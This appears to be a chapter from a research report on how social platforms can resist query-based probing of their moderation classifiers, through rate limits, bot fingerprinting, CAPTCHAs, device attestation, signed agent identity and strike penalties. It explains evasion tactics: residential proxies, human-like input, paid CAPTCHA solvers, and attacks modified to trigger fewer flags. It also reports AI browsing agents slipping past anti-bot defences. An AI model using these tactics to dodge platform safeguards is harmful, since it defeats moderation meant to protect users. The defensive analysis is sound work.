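The obvious choice for logged-in visitors is to count requests per account. X adds up an account's actions on the web, on phones and through other programs, so switching devices doesn't provide a fresh allowance. Cloudflare's system counts per network address, which also works for visitors without an account. But many people in an office or on a mobile network may share one address, so a strict limit can block them for someone else's activity.

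Counting per device avoids some of this unfairness, but a prober can fake devices. As Clark describes in *Scraping by the Numbers*, scrapers uploaded lists of phone numbers to Facebook's contact importer from many simulated phones, partly to stay under rate and data limits. A platform can also count per network, grouping a whole block of addresses together. This catches someone who switches between neighbouring addresses, but it affects even more bystanders.

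A rate limit is stronger if it applies to something that is hard to get. Let's Encrypt (2025), which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections, had to prevent abuse without asking for contact details or verifying an email address. It chose to limit the number of certificates per week for each registered domain, because domains are limited and cost money. A social network has no equally natural choice, since signing up is free. It can make accounts harder to get, for example by requiring a phone number, but that also deters honest newcomers.

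OWASP also recommends a cap across all users, to catch attacks by many actors working together. This makes sense for a small prediction service, where a few thousand extra queries stand out. It wouldn't reveal a prober on a large social network. Facebook already handled about five billion writes a day in 2011, so 1,752 more would be too few to notice.

### What happens at the limit

Platforms usually refuse an action that exceeds a rate limit. X shows an error message identifying which limit the user has reached, and the user can try again later. Programs that exceed a web service's limit usually receive error code 429 ("too many requests").

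Clear refusals help legitimate programs adjust their pace. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) tested ways for independent programs to share a quota, which cut refusals by 70% to 97% but made the work take 12% to 28% longer. Clear refusals also help a prober, who can tell that the classifier never processed the picture and send it again later.

Slowing the replies reveals less to the prober, who can't be sure whether the delay is deliberate or the server is busy. X says it may temporarily lower its limits during heavy use. But the prober still gets every label, so slowing the replies works only if the delay is long.

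A challenge such as a CAPTCHA reveals that the platform suspects automation. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) compares the defences of five social networks and reports that TikTok uses CAPTCHAs and that X locks suspicious accounts behind anti-spam challenges.

The platform can also degrade its answers without telling the user, for example by adding noise to the model's output, which OWASP lists as a possible response. The prober could then collect wrong labels without any sign of the change. Adding noise suits a service that returns scores, where a small error does little harm. A social network that randomly changed its decisions would publish some forbidden pictures and block some harmless ones. Hiding a suspicious account's posts from other people, as Facebook has done with suspected phishing messages, avoids exposing them to the forbidden pictures.

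A suspended account can't send any more queries. According to Casoria and Romano, X permanently suspends accounts for bypassing rate limits or for automation outside its official API. The prober then knows that the platform has caught them, but not necessarily which action led to the suspension.

Platforms also suspend accounts for what they post, which can stop a prober long before a volume limit does. Under the 2023 policy that Debenedetti and colleagues cite, Meta blocked an account from creating content for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and further violations could lead to the loss of the account. In their laboratory test, the classifier flagged 244 of RayS's 328 queries. If every flag counted as a violation, an account would reach its seventh after about ten uploads, which would take about six minutes at Twitter's old rate of 100 posts an hour.

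### Charging for each query with computation

A service can require a prober's computer to do some work for each query instead of making the prober wait. In a proof-of-work scheme, the service sends the user a random string. The user's computer has to find a number that, when combined with the string and put through a scrambling function, produces a result starting with a set number of zeros. The only known way to find one is trial and error. If the result has to start with 20 binary zeros, this takes about a million attempts on average, and each additional zero doubles the work. The service can check the answer with a single calculation.

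Extra accounts don't reduce the total computation, because every query requires the same amount whoever sends it, but extra or faster computers shorten the time it takes. At one second of computation per query, 100,000 queries take 28 hours on one machine, while 1,752 take only 29 minutes. To match the delay of Twitter's old limit, each post would need 36 seconds of computation. Honest users would have to wait that long too, and longer on an old phone.

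In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), Dziedzic and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a scheme that estimates how much each query reveals about the model and sets harder puzzles for more revealing queries. They reported that it could multiply the computation needed for extraction by up to 100, while at most about doubling it for regular users. They designed it for services that sell predictions, where queries usually come from a program running on a capable computer. On a social network, the puzzles would run on users' phones and drain their batteries.

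## How does a platform recognise automated traffic?

A rate limit that applies to everyone has to be high enough for the busiest honest users. If a platform can tell programs from people, it can set a much lower limit for programs or block them. Bot operators can fake most of the clues platforms rely on, but doing so takes money or time, or slows the bot down, and a prober has to keep it up for hundreds or thousands of queries.

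### Network and protocol fingerprints

The simplest clue is the network address. Most people browse from homes, offices and phones, so a request from a data centre is more likely to come from a program. Bot operators can hide this by paying for connections in ordinary households. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested older automation tools and AI browsing agents, in which a language model operates a web browser, on websites that recorded every visit. Two of the cloud-based agents used household connections, and a reputation service attributed only 1% to 2% of their addresses to data centres, compared with 88% for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which is also cloud-based.

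A platform can also check how a visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection. Before encryption starts, the software sends a list of the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Chrome, Firefox and a simple download script send different lists. The server can condense the list into a short code, called a TLS fingerprint after the encryption protocol, and compare it with the codes of known programs. If a visitor claims to use Chrome but sends a script's list, the claim is probably false.

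A bot operator can pass a TLS fingerprint check by running a real browser, which takes much more memory and processing power than a script. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, agents running in Chrome on the researchers' own computers often had the same TLS fingerprints as a person using Chrome on those computers.

### Contradictions in the browser and device

Once a page has loaded, its code can read many details of the visitor's browser and device, such as the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. These details are consistent on an ordinary computer, but someone who changes a few of them to disguise a program can easily create a contradiction.

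Crawl4AI, an open-source crawling tool, reported an old browser version in its requests, but another browser interface gave the true one. Its "stealth" mode also returned a value for the notification permission that the web standard doesn't include. Anti-bot defences blocked some tools more often with stealth mode on than with it off. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

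Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether a visit came from a person or an automated tool, and which tool it was. It was right 45% of the time using TLS fingerprints alone, 60% using network addresses, 93% using browser details and 99% using all three. But all the human visits came from two of the researchers' own Linux machines. The result shows that the tools differed from one another and from those two machines, but not how often the classifier would mistake someone with an unusual phone or a privacy-focused browser for a bot.

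### Timing, typing and pointer movements

Wang and colleagues compared how seven AI browsing agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a specially built website. Agents that typed letter by letter averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, far less than any person. Other agents pasted whole passages. The agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked, whereas the students' moved there continuously.

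The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are right, and has a maximum of 1. A classifier that used browser details to tell the agents apart from each other and from humans scored only 0.82, mainly because three of the agents could have identical browser fingerprints. One that used behaviour scored 0.999, and one that used both made no mistakes on the test data.

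The behavioural classifier did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised this to between 0.93 and 0.97. Performance levelled off after about one minute of observing the visitor with both kinds of data and three minutes with behaviour alone, which is longer than it takes to upload a picture.

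Bots can imitate human movements, and a detector that has never encountered a particular imitation may miss it. The doctoral dissertation *Emerging Threats to Online Security* (See, 2025) describes a simple classifier trained to distinguish real typing from artificial typing. It was 98.7% accurate when the test bots used the same typing generator as in training, but its accuracy fell to 49.5%, no better than chance, against a more sophisticated generator.

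Imitating human behaviour still slows the bot down. If convincing pauses and movements take 30 seconds per upload, the 1,752 queries of a typical HopSkipJump attack take almost 15 hours. A program could avoid this delay by sending requests straight to the platform's servers without opening the page, but the platform would notice the lack of pointer and keyboard activity. The job site Indeed requires such requests to carry a token that its page normally obtains in the background, and shows a CAPTCHA if the token is missing.

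### The order and variety of actions

People browse around a website, while a script often fetches only the files its task requires. See trained a classifier on request patterns, including the share of requests that led to errors, the share that fetched style files, and how much the pauses between requests varied. The classifier was 89% accurate after 10 requests and 98% after 200.

See then combined this classifier with one based on mouse movements. In the larger of two tests, the combination caught 252 of 268 bot sessions (94%) and flagged none of the 49 human sessions. The bots were simulations written for the experiment, and the method excluded phones, which have no mouse.

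A program that only uploads a picture, checks whether it appears and uploads the next one has an unusually narrow routine. To look normal, it would also have to read posts, follow links and do other things that reveal nothing about the classifier. These extra actions take time and may count against other rate limits.

### Hidden traps

A page can contain a link or form field that people can't see but programs can find in the page's code. A visitor who clicks the link or fills in the field is almost certainly a program. *Defending Job Platforms from Non-Genuine Applications Using Layered Detection and Anomaly Modeling* (Gangula, Alluri and colleagues, 2026) describes how Indeed uses such traps against automated job applications. It reports that the traps raise almost no false alarms but mainly catch unsophisticated bots.

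Indeed also changes the internal names of buttons and fields whenever it builds a new version of the site. This breaks scripts that look for the old names, so their operators have to keep repairing them. An AI agent that works from screenshots is less affected, because it finds buttons by their appearance and doesn't see the hidden fields.

### CAPTCHAs

AI systems now solve many simpler CAPTCHAs, such as those that ask visitors to read distorted letters or select pictures. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, and the best model solved 90%. On harder versions of five of those kinds, the best result was 62%.

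The models did much worse when the test also examined how they reached the answer, for example whether they had dragged a puzzle piece along a plausible path. The best score was then 45%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had led the plain test, fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight kinds of puzzle. These models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, but *DarKnight* (October 2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 solved less than half of a set of heavily defended CAPTCHAs from the dark web.

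Bot operators can also pay commercial services to solve the puzzles. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these services, which use software, human workers or both. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2, Google's checkbox and picture puzzle, in every one of 100 attempts.

| Solver | Challenge | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI model | Ten plain kinds | 90% | Song and colleagues |
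| Best AI model | Five harder versions | 62% | Song and colleagues |
| Best AI model | Eight kinds, with checks on the solving process | 45% | Song and colleagues |
| Most general-purpose AI models | Heavily defended dark-web puzzles | 22–46% | *DarKnight* |
| Paid services | reCAPTCHA v2 | 100% | Ousat and colleagues |
| Paid services | reCAPTCHA v3 (no puzzle) | 23% on average | Ousat and colleagues |

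A prober can get in even with a low success rate. A program that solves 45% of puzzles needs about 2.2 attempts per success on average, so the platform also has to limit failed attempts.

The paid services charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 solutions. Even if a platform demanded a CAPTCHA for every upload, solving the puzzles for 1,752 queries would cost less than $9. The delay would matter more, because the typical service took about 50 seconds per puzzle, or about 24 hours in total if the prober has to solve them one after another.

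CAPTCHAs also take up honest users' time. Cloudflare has estimated, as cited by See, that people worldwide spend a total of 500 years a day on them. Many websites have therefore switched to checks that run in the background. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, gives each session a score between 0 and 1 without showing a puzzle. Ousat and colleagues found it on about two thirds of the 35,786 sites where they detected one of four major anti-bot products.

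The paid solving services did poorly against reCAPTCHA v3 because it gave them no puzzle to solve. AI agents passed it reliably when they ran in a browser with a long-established Google account and a history of ordinary use. This kind of background check therefore requires a bot operator to obtain a trusted identity instead of solving a puzzle. It can also disadvantage honest people. See cites evidence that reCAPTCHA gives lower scores to visitors who aren't logged in to Google.

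### Device attestation

Many phones and computers contain secure hardware that can prove a device is genuine. The hardware holds a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. When the platform sends a random number, the device signs it with the key, and the platform checks the signature. Software that imitates a phone has no such key, so the simulated phones that scrapers used against Facebook's contact importer would fail this check.

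If a platform required attestation that each request came from a genuine device, bot operators would have to buy or rent real devices. If it also limited the number of accounts or uploads per device, faster attacks would cost more. But a genuine phone can still run a script, so attestation is good evidence that a request came from a real device but much weaker evidence that a person made it. Attestation can also shut out people whose devices are old or lack the required hardware.

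### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if probing is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 sessions are probing, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. It raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if p is the share of sessions that are probing, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of honest sessions that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

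pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Lowering f to 0.1% cuts the false alarms to 999 and raises the share of correct alarms to 49%. For 90% of alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in 9,500 honest sessions.

Laboratory studies are usually too small to show that a detector is this accurate. The combined detector in See's larger test flagged none of 49 human sessions, but a detector with a 6% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data for testing, including about 109 human sessions. Their detector flagged none of them, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.7%. At that rate, a million human sessions would produce 27,000 false alarms.

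The Indeed system provides evidence from a live platform that handles tens of millions of applications a week, though its numbers are harder to interpret. It uses six signals: the reCAPTCHA score, whether clicks come from a real browser, whether the visitor triggered a trap, the number of applications per minute and per hour, and the time taken to reach the preview page. An isolation forest algorithm repeatedly splits past sessions at random values of these signals. Unusual sessions are separated from the rest after fewer splits, so they get a higher anomaly score.

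In a comparison on 10 million sessions, the isolation forest flagged 2%, with what Gangula and colleagues call a false-positive rate of 3%. This appears to be the share of flagged sessions that later led to a positive hiring outcome. Most honest applicants don't get the job, so the share of flagged sessions that were honest is probably much higher. But the system flagged only 2% of all sessions, so if most sessions were honest, it can't have flagged much more than 2% of the honest ones. Because Indeed had no reliable labels for the bots, nobody knows what share of them the system caught. After launch, the company estimated that abuse fell by 10%.

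### Graded responses

If the platform in the example banned everyone its first detector flagged, it would ban more than ten honest users for every prober. If it showed them a CAPTCHA instead, the same 9,990 people would each lose a minute. It could also lower their upload limit to, for example, 50 pictures a day. Few ordinary users would notice, but the limit would delay a prober with one account by weeks.

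A mild response also gives the platform time to collect more evidence. A second detector that is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes would flag about 903 of the 950 probing sessions and only about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be right. The improvement is usually smaller because real detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag someone with an unusual browser.

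Indeed's system responds in stages. It lets about 96% of sessions through and records about 3% for later review. Fewer than 1% get a visible CAPTCHA, which the applicant has 90 seconds to solve. For the most extreme cases and repeat offenders, Indeed can hold the application until the applicant clicks an emailed link, or impose a wait of up to 24 hours. People who use screen readers skip the CAPTCHA and confirm by email. According to Gangula and colleagues, fewer than 0.12% of legitimate applicants gave up because of these measures.

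A platform worried about probing would need to change some of these choices. Indeed exempts anyone who solves a CAPTCHA from further ones for 24 hours, which helps people applying for several jobs but would let a prober send a day's queries after solving one puzzle. An exemption for a fixed number of uploads would be safer. Indeed also lets applications through whenever its scoring service fails, because it would rather admit some bots than turn away every applicant.

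### Programs that act for honest users

Platforms could once treat most automation as suspicious, except for search engines and other known crawlers. Personal AI agents have made this harder. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, December 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's agent (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

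Agents like these can make even a perfect automation detector poor at identifying probing. Suppose that, of the million sessions, 1,000 are probing and another 50,000 come from personal agents doing harmless errands. A detector that flagged every automated session and no human ones would raise 51,000 alarms, and only about 2% of them would be for probing.

Existing defences also have trouble detecting agents that run on a user's own computer. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, two such agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence, including combinations of defences, though Claude for Chrome did so with only one of the two models tested. Some agents restrict themselves, however. In experiments by Ousat and colleagues, Perplexity's Comet refused to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication.

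A platform that wants to allow helpful agents has to identify who is responsible for each agent and limit what the agent can do. An agent that uploads its owner's holiday pictures is harmless, but one that uploads 1,752 versions of the same picture is probably probing the classifier, even if it uses a real person's account.

### Signed agent identity

Web Bot Auth gives agents a hard-to-forge way to identify themselves. The company behind an agent publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs part of a request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A program claiming to be ChatGPT Agent can't produce a valid signature without OpenAI's private key. Once the website has verified an agent, it can give the agent its own rate limit, or complain to the company if the agent causes problems.

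In May 2026 Wang and colleagues described Web Bot Auth as an emerging mechanism that many bot-detection companies had already added to their products. ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests when Fayolle and colleagues tested it in early 2026. But Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's Atlas browser, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that did not use Web Bot Auth.

Their main objection is that signing is voluntary. A malicious operator can leave out the signature, and even a participating agent can choose which requests to sign, so the website still needs other ways to recognise programs. The website also can't tell the user's intentions from a valid signature, so someone could use a signed agent for probing.

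Agents may have little reason to sign their requests if websites use the signature to block them. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, only one of seven agents, Manus, was fully blocked. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, and the researchers suspect it was blocked because it identified itself. The other six completed their tasks. Agents have more reason to sign if it gets them better access than staying anonymous.

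### Anonymous credentials with a limit

Another proposal would limit each visitor's activity without revealing who the visitor is, or whether the visitor is a person or a program. It builds on Privacy Pass, a system that gives someone who solves one CAPTCHA several digital tokens to use instead of solving more. The visitor's browser creates a random number and disguises it mathematically. The token issuer signs the disguised number, and the browser removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. A website can check the signature and refuse reused numbers, but neither the website nor the issuer can tell from the token who received it.

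The issuer turns this into a rate limit by giving each person or device a fixed number of tokens per day. If each upload required a token and each device received 100 a day, 1,752 queries would take about 18 days with one device. An honest user's agent could use tokens from the same allowance, so the platform wouldn't have to work out whether a program was involved.

A limit enforced with anonymous tokens is only as strong as the check the issuer makes before handing them out. If solving a CAPTCHA is enough, a prober can pay a service to get more tokens. Tying tokens to device attestation is harder to abuse, but it gives device makers some control over who can use the web, and an attacker with many devices still gets an allowance for each. A platform that knows its visitors only by their tokens also can't tell that the same device submitted a hundred flagged pictures.

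Anonymous credentials are further from widespread use than signed identities. In 2025, See considered hardware-based proofs promising but said they needed substantial infrastructure and widespread adoption. In 2026, Fayolle and colleagues still listed Private Access Tokens, which are anonymous credentials backed by device hardware, among the measures that future defences might rely on.

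## Why are reading and writing defended differently?

Probing a classifier on a social platform usually takes two steps per query. The prober submits a test input, such as a picture, and then checks what happened to it, for example whether it appears. Submitting the input is a write because it changes something on the platform, while checking the result is a read because it only fetches information. A company that sells image classification returns the label in its reply to the picture, so the prober doesn't need a second step. A social platform can limit either step, but the write is usually easier to limit.

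People read much more than they write. Someone who scrolls through a feed for ten minutes may load hundreds of posts, so any limit on reading has to allow for that. Most people post a few times a day at most, so a platform can set a much lower limit on posting without bothering them. X limits unverified accounts to 50 original posts a day, but a person scrolling through a feed could read that many within minutes.

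Writes are also easier to trace. The platform stores each upload with the account that made it, and other users can see and report it. Weeks later, the platform can still compare it with everything else the account has uploaded. A read doesn't change anything, and visitors can view many public pages without an account. The platform can log reads, but one logged page view gives little indication of why the visitor wanted the page.

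The reads in a probe are particularly hard to limit. Someone who uploads 1,752 pictures only has to look at 1,752 of their own posts, spread over as much time as the uploads took. On Facebook, they may not have to look at all, because Meta notifies users when it removes their content and lists their violations on a page called Account Status, according to its *Restricting accounts*. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, calls on platforms to send timely notices that name the broken rule and to let users download their record. Honest users need this information to understand and contest a decision, but it also gives a prober a list of rejected uploads.

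### What a flagged upload costs

A platform can also treat some writes more harshly than others. Debenedetti and colleagues express this in a formula for the cost of an attack:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and c₀ is the base cost of each, including bandwidth, storage and any delay from rate limits. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the additional penalty for each, such as progress towards a suspension. Earlier research compared attacks by Q_total alone, which makes sense if a service charges the same fee for every query and doesn't restrict what customers send.

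To estimate the two costs, the researchers compared Facebook's and Twitter's generous 2023 upload limits with the number of violations that led to a restriction, which they took to be roughly five to ten. They concluded that one account could send at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many non-flagged queries as flagged ones. If the penalty for a flag is 1, the base cost is 0.001 or less. HopSkipJump made 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged, so its total cost is 1,752 × 0.001 + 953 × 1, or about 955, with flagged queries accounting for 99.8% of it.

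At least half of the queries were flagged in every attack the researchers tested on ImageNet. ImageNet has no forbidden pictures, so they counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the picture its original label. These attacks work close to the decision boundary, and where the boundary is nearly flat, a small random change lands on the flagged side about half the time.

| Attack | Measure of change | Flagged queries | Share of all queries | Accounts, at seven flags each |
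|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | l2 norm | 4,975 | 51% | 711 |
| Boundary Attack | l2 norm | 3,843 | 84% | 549 |
| Sign-OPT | l2 norm | 1,528 | 53% | 219 |
| HopSkipJump | l2 norm | 953 | 54% | 137 |
| HopSkipJump | l-infinity norm | 1,789 | 50% | 256 |
| RayS | l-infinity norm | 244 | 74% | 35 |

The last column divides the flagged queries by seven, the number of violations that led to a one-day posting ban under Meta's 2023 policy. By this measure, even RayS uses up 35 accounts on one picture. Twitter's old rate limit alone would have delayed it by only a few hours.

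The researchers also designed versions of the attacks that trigger fewer flags. On the commercial nudity detector, the original RayS had sent 225 queries and triggered 172 flags, while a modified version sent 311 queries but triggered only 79. Under the same Meta policy, the modified attack would use up 12 accounts instead of 25. With the base cost at 0.001, its total cost is 79.3, less than half the original's 172.2.

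The researchers attacked a paid detection service, not a social platform. Customers are expected to send the service nude pictures and aren't punished for it. The numbers of accounts are therefore calculated from a published policy, not from suspensions observed on a real platform.

Avoiding flags can also require far more queries. On ImageNet, a modified version of HopSkipJump triggered about a third fewer flags than the original but sent more than 1,400 times as many non-flagged queries, over a million in total. Sending these from one account would take more than 15 months at 2,400 posts a day, or about 62 years at X's current limit of 50 original posts a day. Penalties for flagged posts and a limit on all posts therefore work well together against this attack. They do less against the modified RayS, whose 311 queries would take about six days at 50 a day.

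### Meta's current penalties

Meta still imposes the one-day restriction at the seventh violation. It counts violations as "strikes" and, according to its page on restrictions, last updated in November 2024, usually penalises Facebook accounts as follows:

| Strikes | Usual penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2–6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No new content for 1 day |
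| 8 | No new content for 3 days |
| 9 | No new content for 7 days |
| 10 or more | No new content for 30 days |

These thresholds date from a reform in February 2023. Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) quotes an outside expert who welcomed the "higher strike-to-penalty thresholds" as more proportionate. Silicon Republic quotes Meta's argument that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation, and that saving heavier penalties for the seventh strike spares well-intentioned users while still removing bad actors. The thresholds also let a prober trigger six flags on each account before losing the ability to post.

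An attacker can also eventually reuse an account that has seven strikes. If every flag counted as a strike and Meta never disabled the account, it could collect seven strikes on the first day, three more by the eleventh day, and one every 30 days after that, for a total of 21 in the first year. RayS's 244 flags would still take 12 accounts a year, and the classifier would probably have changed by then.

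The real number of accounts could be higher or lower, because other parts of the policy affect it. Under Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, an account may face 30-day restrictions or removal after five strikes. If each account lasted only five flags, HopSkipJump would use up 191 accounts and RayS 49. Meta also disables accounts that people create to get around its restrictions. For the worst material, such as child sexual exploitation, a single violation can be enough for Meta to disable an account, so the attacker could lose an account with every flagged query.

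Other rules reduce the penalty for being flagged. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, some removals don't lead to a strike, several removals at once may count as one, and strikes expire after a year. Users can also appeal. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* describes a short exercise that removes a first strike, and millions of users have had strikes removed this way.

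The Oversight Board criticised the rules as hard to follow and partly contradictory. One page lists 30-day restrictions after five strikes, and another lists them after ten. The Board also found that the rules work differently on Instagram than on Facebook. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations and only stops them from broadcasting live, which requires more than 1,000 followers. Meta had restricted the account in the Board's case ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the account had still not reached the threshold for automatic removal.

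The calculation of how many accounts a prober would use up therefore doesn't apply to Instagram. A prober there could keep uploading until Meta disabled the account, and Meta doesn't publish how many strikes that takes. The Board suggested making offending accounts read-only for a set period. It had abusive posters in mind, but the penalty would also work against probing, because it stops uploads without cutting the person off from the rest of the platform.

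### Testing words on YouTube

The Verge's *YouTube moderation bots punish videos tagged as ‘gay’ or ‘lesbian,’ study finds* describes a 2019 experiment in which three people tested thousands of words on YouTube to find out which ones got videos demonetised, or made ineligible for advertising. They were Een, from the commentary channel Nerd City, Andrew, who runs the channel YouTube Analyzed, and Sealow, the head of the research firm Ocelot AI. They uploaded videos one to two seconds long, with nothing in the picture or sound that could cause demonetisation, so that only the tested words could affect the result. About two hours after each upload, they could see whether YouTube had approved the video for advertising.

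Andrew tested about 15,300 words by hand between 2 June and 5 July, an average of 450 a day. In a second round, from 6 to 21 July, Sealow tested 14,000 words, about 875 a day, with a program that used YouTube's official data interface. Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency* (2019) reports that the words appeared as the titles of unlisted videos, on a channel with no earlier demonetisation problems. The team's published spreadsheet contains 15,296 terms.

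Some of the results looked arbitrary. YouTube always demonetised "abortion" but never "abortions". It consistently demonetised "gay", while "lesbian" and "queer" gave mixed results. When the team replaced "gay" or "lesbian" with "happy" or "friend" in longer titles it had written, the demonetised videos became eligible for advertising every time. YouTube denied having a list of LGBTQ words that trigger demonetisation and said its systems used many signals. Sealow thought the classifier had learned the pattern from earlier human decisions, because reviewers had demonetised both sexual discussions and anti-gay videos that used the same words.

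The two-hour wait did little to slow the team, because they could test each word without knowing the previous result. At 450 words a day, about 38 videos would have been waiting for a decision at any time. An evasion attack, which needs each answer before the next query, would have taken 27 days for 328 queries and almost five months for 1,752.

The team also lost almost nothing when an unlisted two-second video was flagged and lost its advertising, so c_flagged was close to zero and only the number of uploads mattered. With a limit of 50 uploads a day, testing the 15,296 terms would have taken ten months. The limit would also have obstructed people who were trying to hold YouTube to account, because the platform can't easily distinguish them from spammers looking for words that won't be flagged.

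### Blocking ten million Twitter users

Platforms may leave some kinds of writing, such as blocking other users, almost unlimited. *User Blocking Considered Harmful?* (Watanabe, Shioji and colleagues, 2018) reported that a single account could block at least ten million Twitter users in five days, an average of 23 per second. On Facebook and Tumblr, one account could block at least three million. Only DeviantArt and eBay seemed to cap total blocks, and Instagram appeared to limit an account's blocks per minute. The researchers knew of no service that used a CAPTCHA or similar check against automated blocking.

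A website could identify a visitor's social-media account by checking which of several prepared accounts had blocked that visitor. Researchers studied this as a privacy problem, unrelated to probing a classifier. To recognise millions of possible visitors, the prepared accounts had to block huge numbers of people.

Watanabe and colleagues argued against limiting blocks, because people who face harassment may need to block many accounts. Among 223,487 Twitter users, the median user had blocked 15 accounts, but 3,770 had blocked more than 1,000. In a survey, over 90% of both Twitter and Facebook users said there should be no limit on how many accounts a person can block.

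A daily limit would be easier to justify than a cap on the total. If Twitter had allowed 1,000 blocks a day, about 98% of the users in the data could have made every block they ever made in a single day, while ten million blocks would have taken 27 years. The exceptions would mostly be people who import long block lists that others have compiled, and a platform could handle those lists separately. Twitter could have set a generous limit that still stopped this abuse, because the abuse involved far more blocks than normal use.

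### Looking up every number on WhatsApp

Limits on reading can exploit a similar gap if the platform counts the right thing. When someone shares their address book with WhatsApp, the app shows which of their contacts have accounts. WhatsApp's servers therefore have to reveal whether a given phone number is registered, and anyone with an account can check numbers that aren't in their address book.

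For *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, mainly at the University of Vienna, generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries and looked them up on WhatsApp between December 2024 and April 2025. They used one university server and five accounts, and did not try to hide. Each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second, and together the sessions checked over 100 million an hour. The researchers found 3.5 billion accounts. They also collected encryption keys, along with profile pictures and short profile texts that users had made public.

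WhatsApp didn't stop the Vienna team, whose only ban was temporary and resulted from the researchers' own mistake. Earlier studies had managed far fewer lookups through the official app, with 10 million numbers in under two and a half hours in 2012 and 50.5 million over 34 days in 2021. The Vienna team used unofficial software that connected directly to WhatsApp's servers and could put 50,000 numbers into one request.

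At 7,000 phone numbers a second, each session needed to send only about one request every seven seconds. An ordinary phone can send requests at that rate, so a limit on the number of requests might never have been triggered. WhatsApp had to count the phone numbers inside each request.

Counting every lookup would create another problem, because the app also looks up people the user already talks to. Someone who exchanges messages with the same 50 friends all year may cause thousands of lookups. WhatsApp solved this by limiting how many different accounts each user can look up over the lifetime of their own account, according to an addendum to the paper, so repeated lookups of the same friend count only once.

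WhatsApp estimates this number instead of storing a list of everyone a user has looked up, which would itself be sensitive. A simple way to do this is to start with a row of m zeros. A scrambling function assigns each phone number a position in the row, and the server changes the digit there to 1. Looking up the same number again changes nothing. If a share V of the digits is still 0, the number of different phone numbers is approximately

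−m × ln(V).

If 400 of the 1,000 digits are now 1, V is 0.6 and the estimate is 511. The estimate exceeds 400 because some phone numbers share a position. WhatsApp uses a method of this kind to enforce an upper limit and as an input to machine-learning models that set stricter limits for likely scrapers. It also restricts how many public profile pictures and texts a user can fetch.

These measures were working by early October 2025, when the researchers helped test them. They had first warned Meta in September 2024 that the servers seemed to have little or no rate limiting. Meta treated a second report in March 2025 as a duplicate and closed a third in April as "not applicable". Serious cooperation began only at the end of August, after the researchers sent Meta a draft and a publication date. WhatsApp said the researchers had exceeded its "intended limits" and that it had already been working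 on some of the new defences.

Cryptographic methods can let a phone find out which contacts are registered without revealing the address book to the company. They would not have prevented scraping on their own, because a scraper can still submit one invented address book after another. Gegenhuber and colleagues therefore point out that these methods also need limits on the number and size of lookups.

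The Vienna study was about collecting data and involved no classifier. It shows that limits on reading can work when abuse requires far more reading than normal use. For example, if each account could look up 10,000 different numbers in its lifetime, checking 63 billion would take 6.3 million accounts. But a prober who checks the results of 1,752 uploads would be well below such a limit.

### Limiting what one request returns

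Other parts of Meta try to find code that would allow oversized requests before they launch a product. A Meta post from February 2025 describes tools that trace each value a visitor can set, such as the number of results, through the company's code. The tools alert the anti-scraping team if that value may determine how much data the server returns.

In the post's invented example, a request for a page's followers includes the number of followers to load. A scraper could ask for all of them at once and stay under any limit on requests. The post recommends capping the number of results per request. With a cap of 50, loading one million followers takes 20,000 requests instead of one, so ordinary rate limits can stop the scraper. People who use the app normally don't notice the change.

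Meta was using these tools on Facebook, Instagram and parts of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. The post doesn't mention WhatsApp, where the Vienna team was checking 50,000 numbers per request at the time. Meta acknowledges that the tools can't find every weakness. The same kind of check, aimed at requests that submit many inputs at once, such as album uploads, could protect a classifier.

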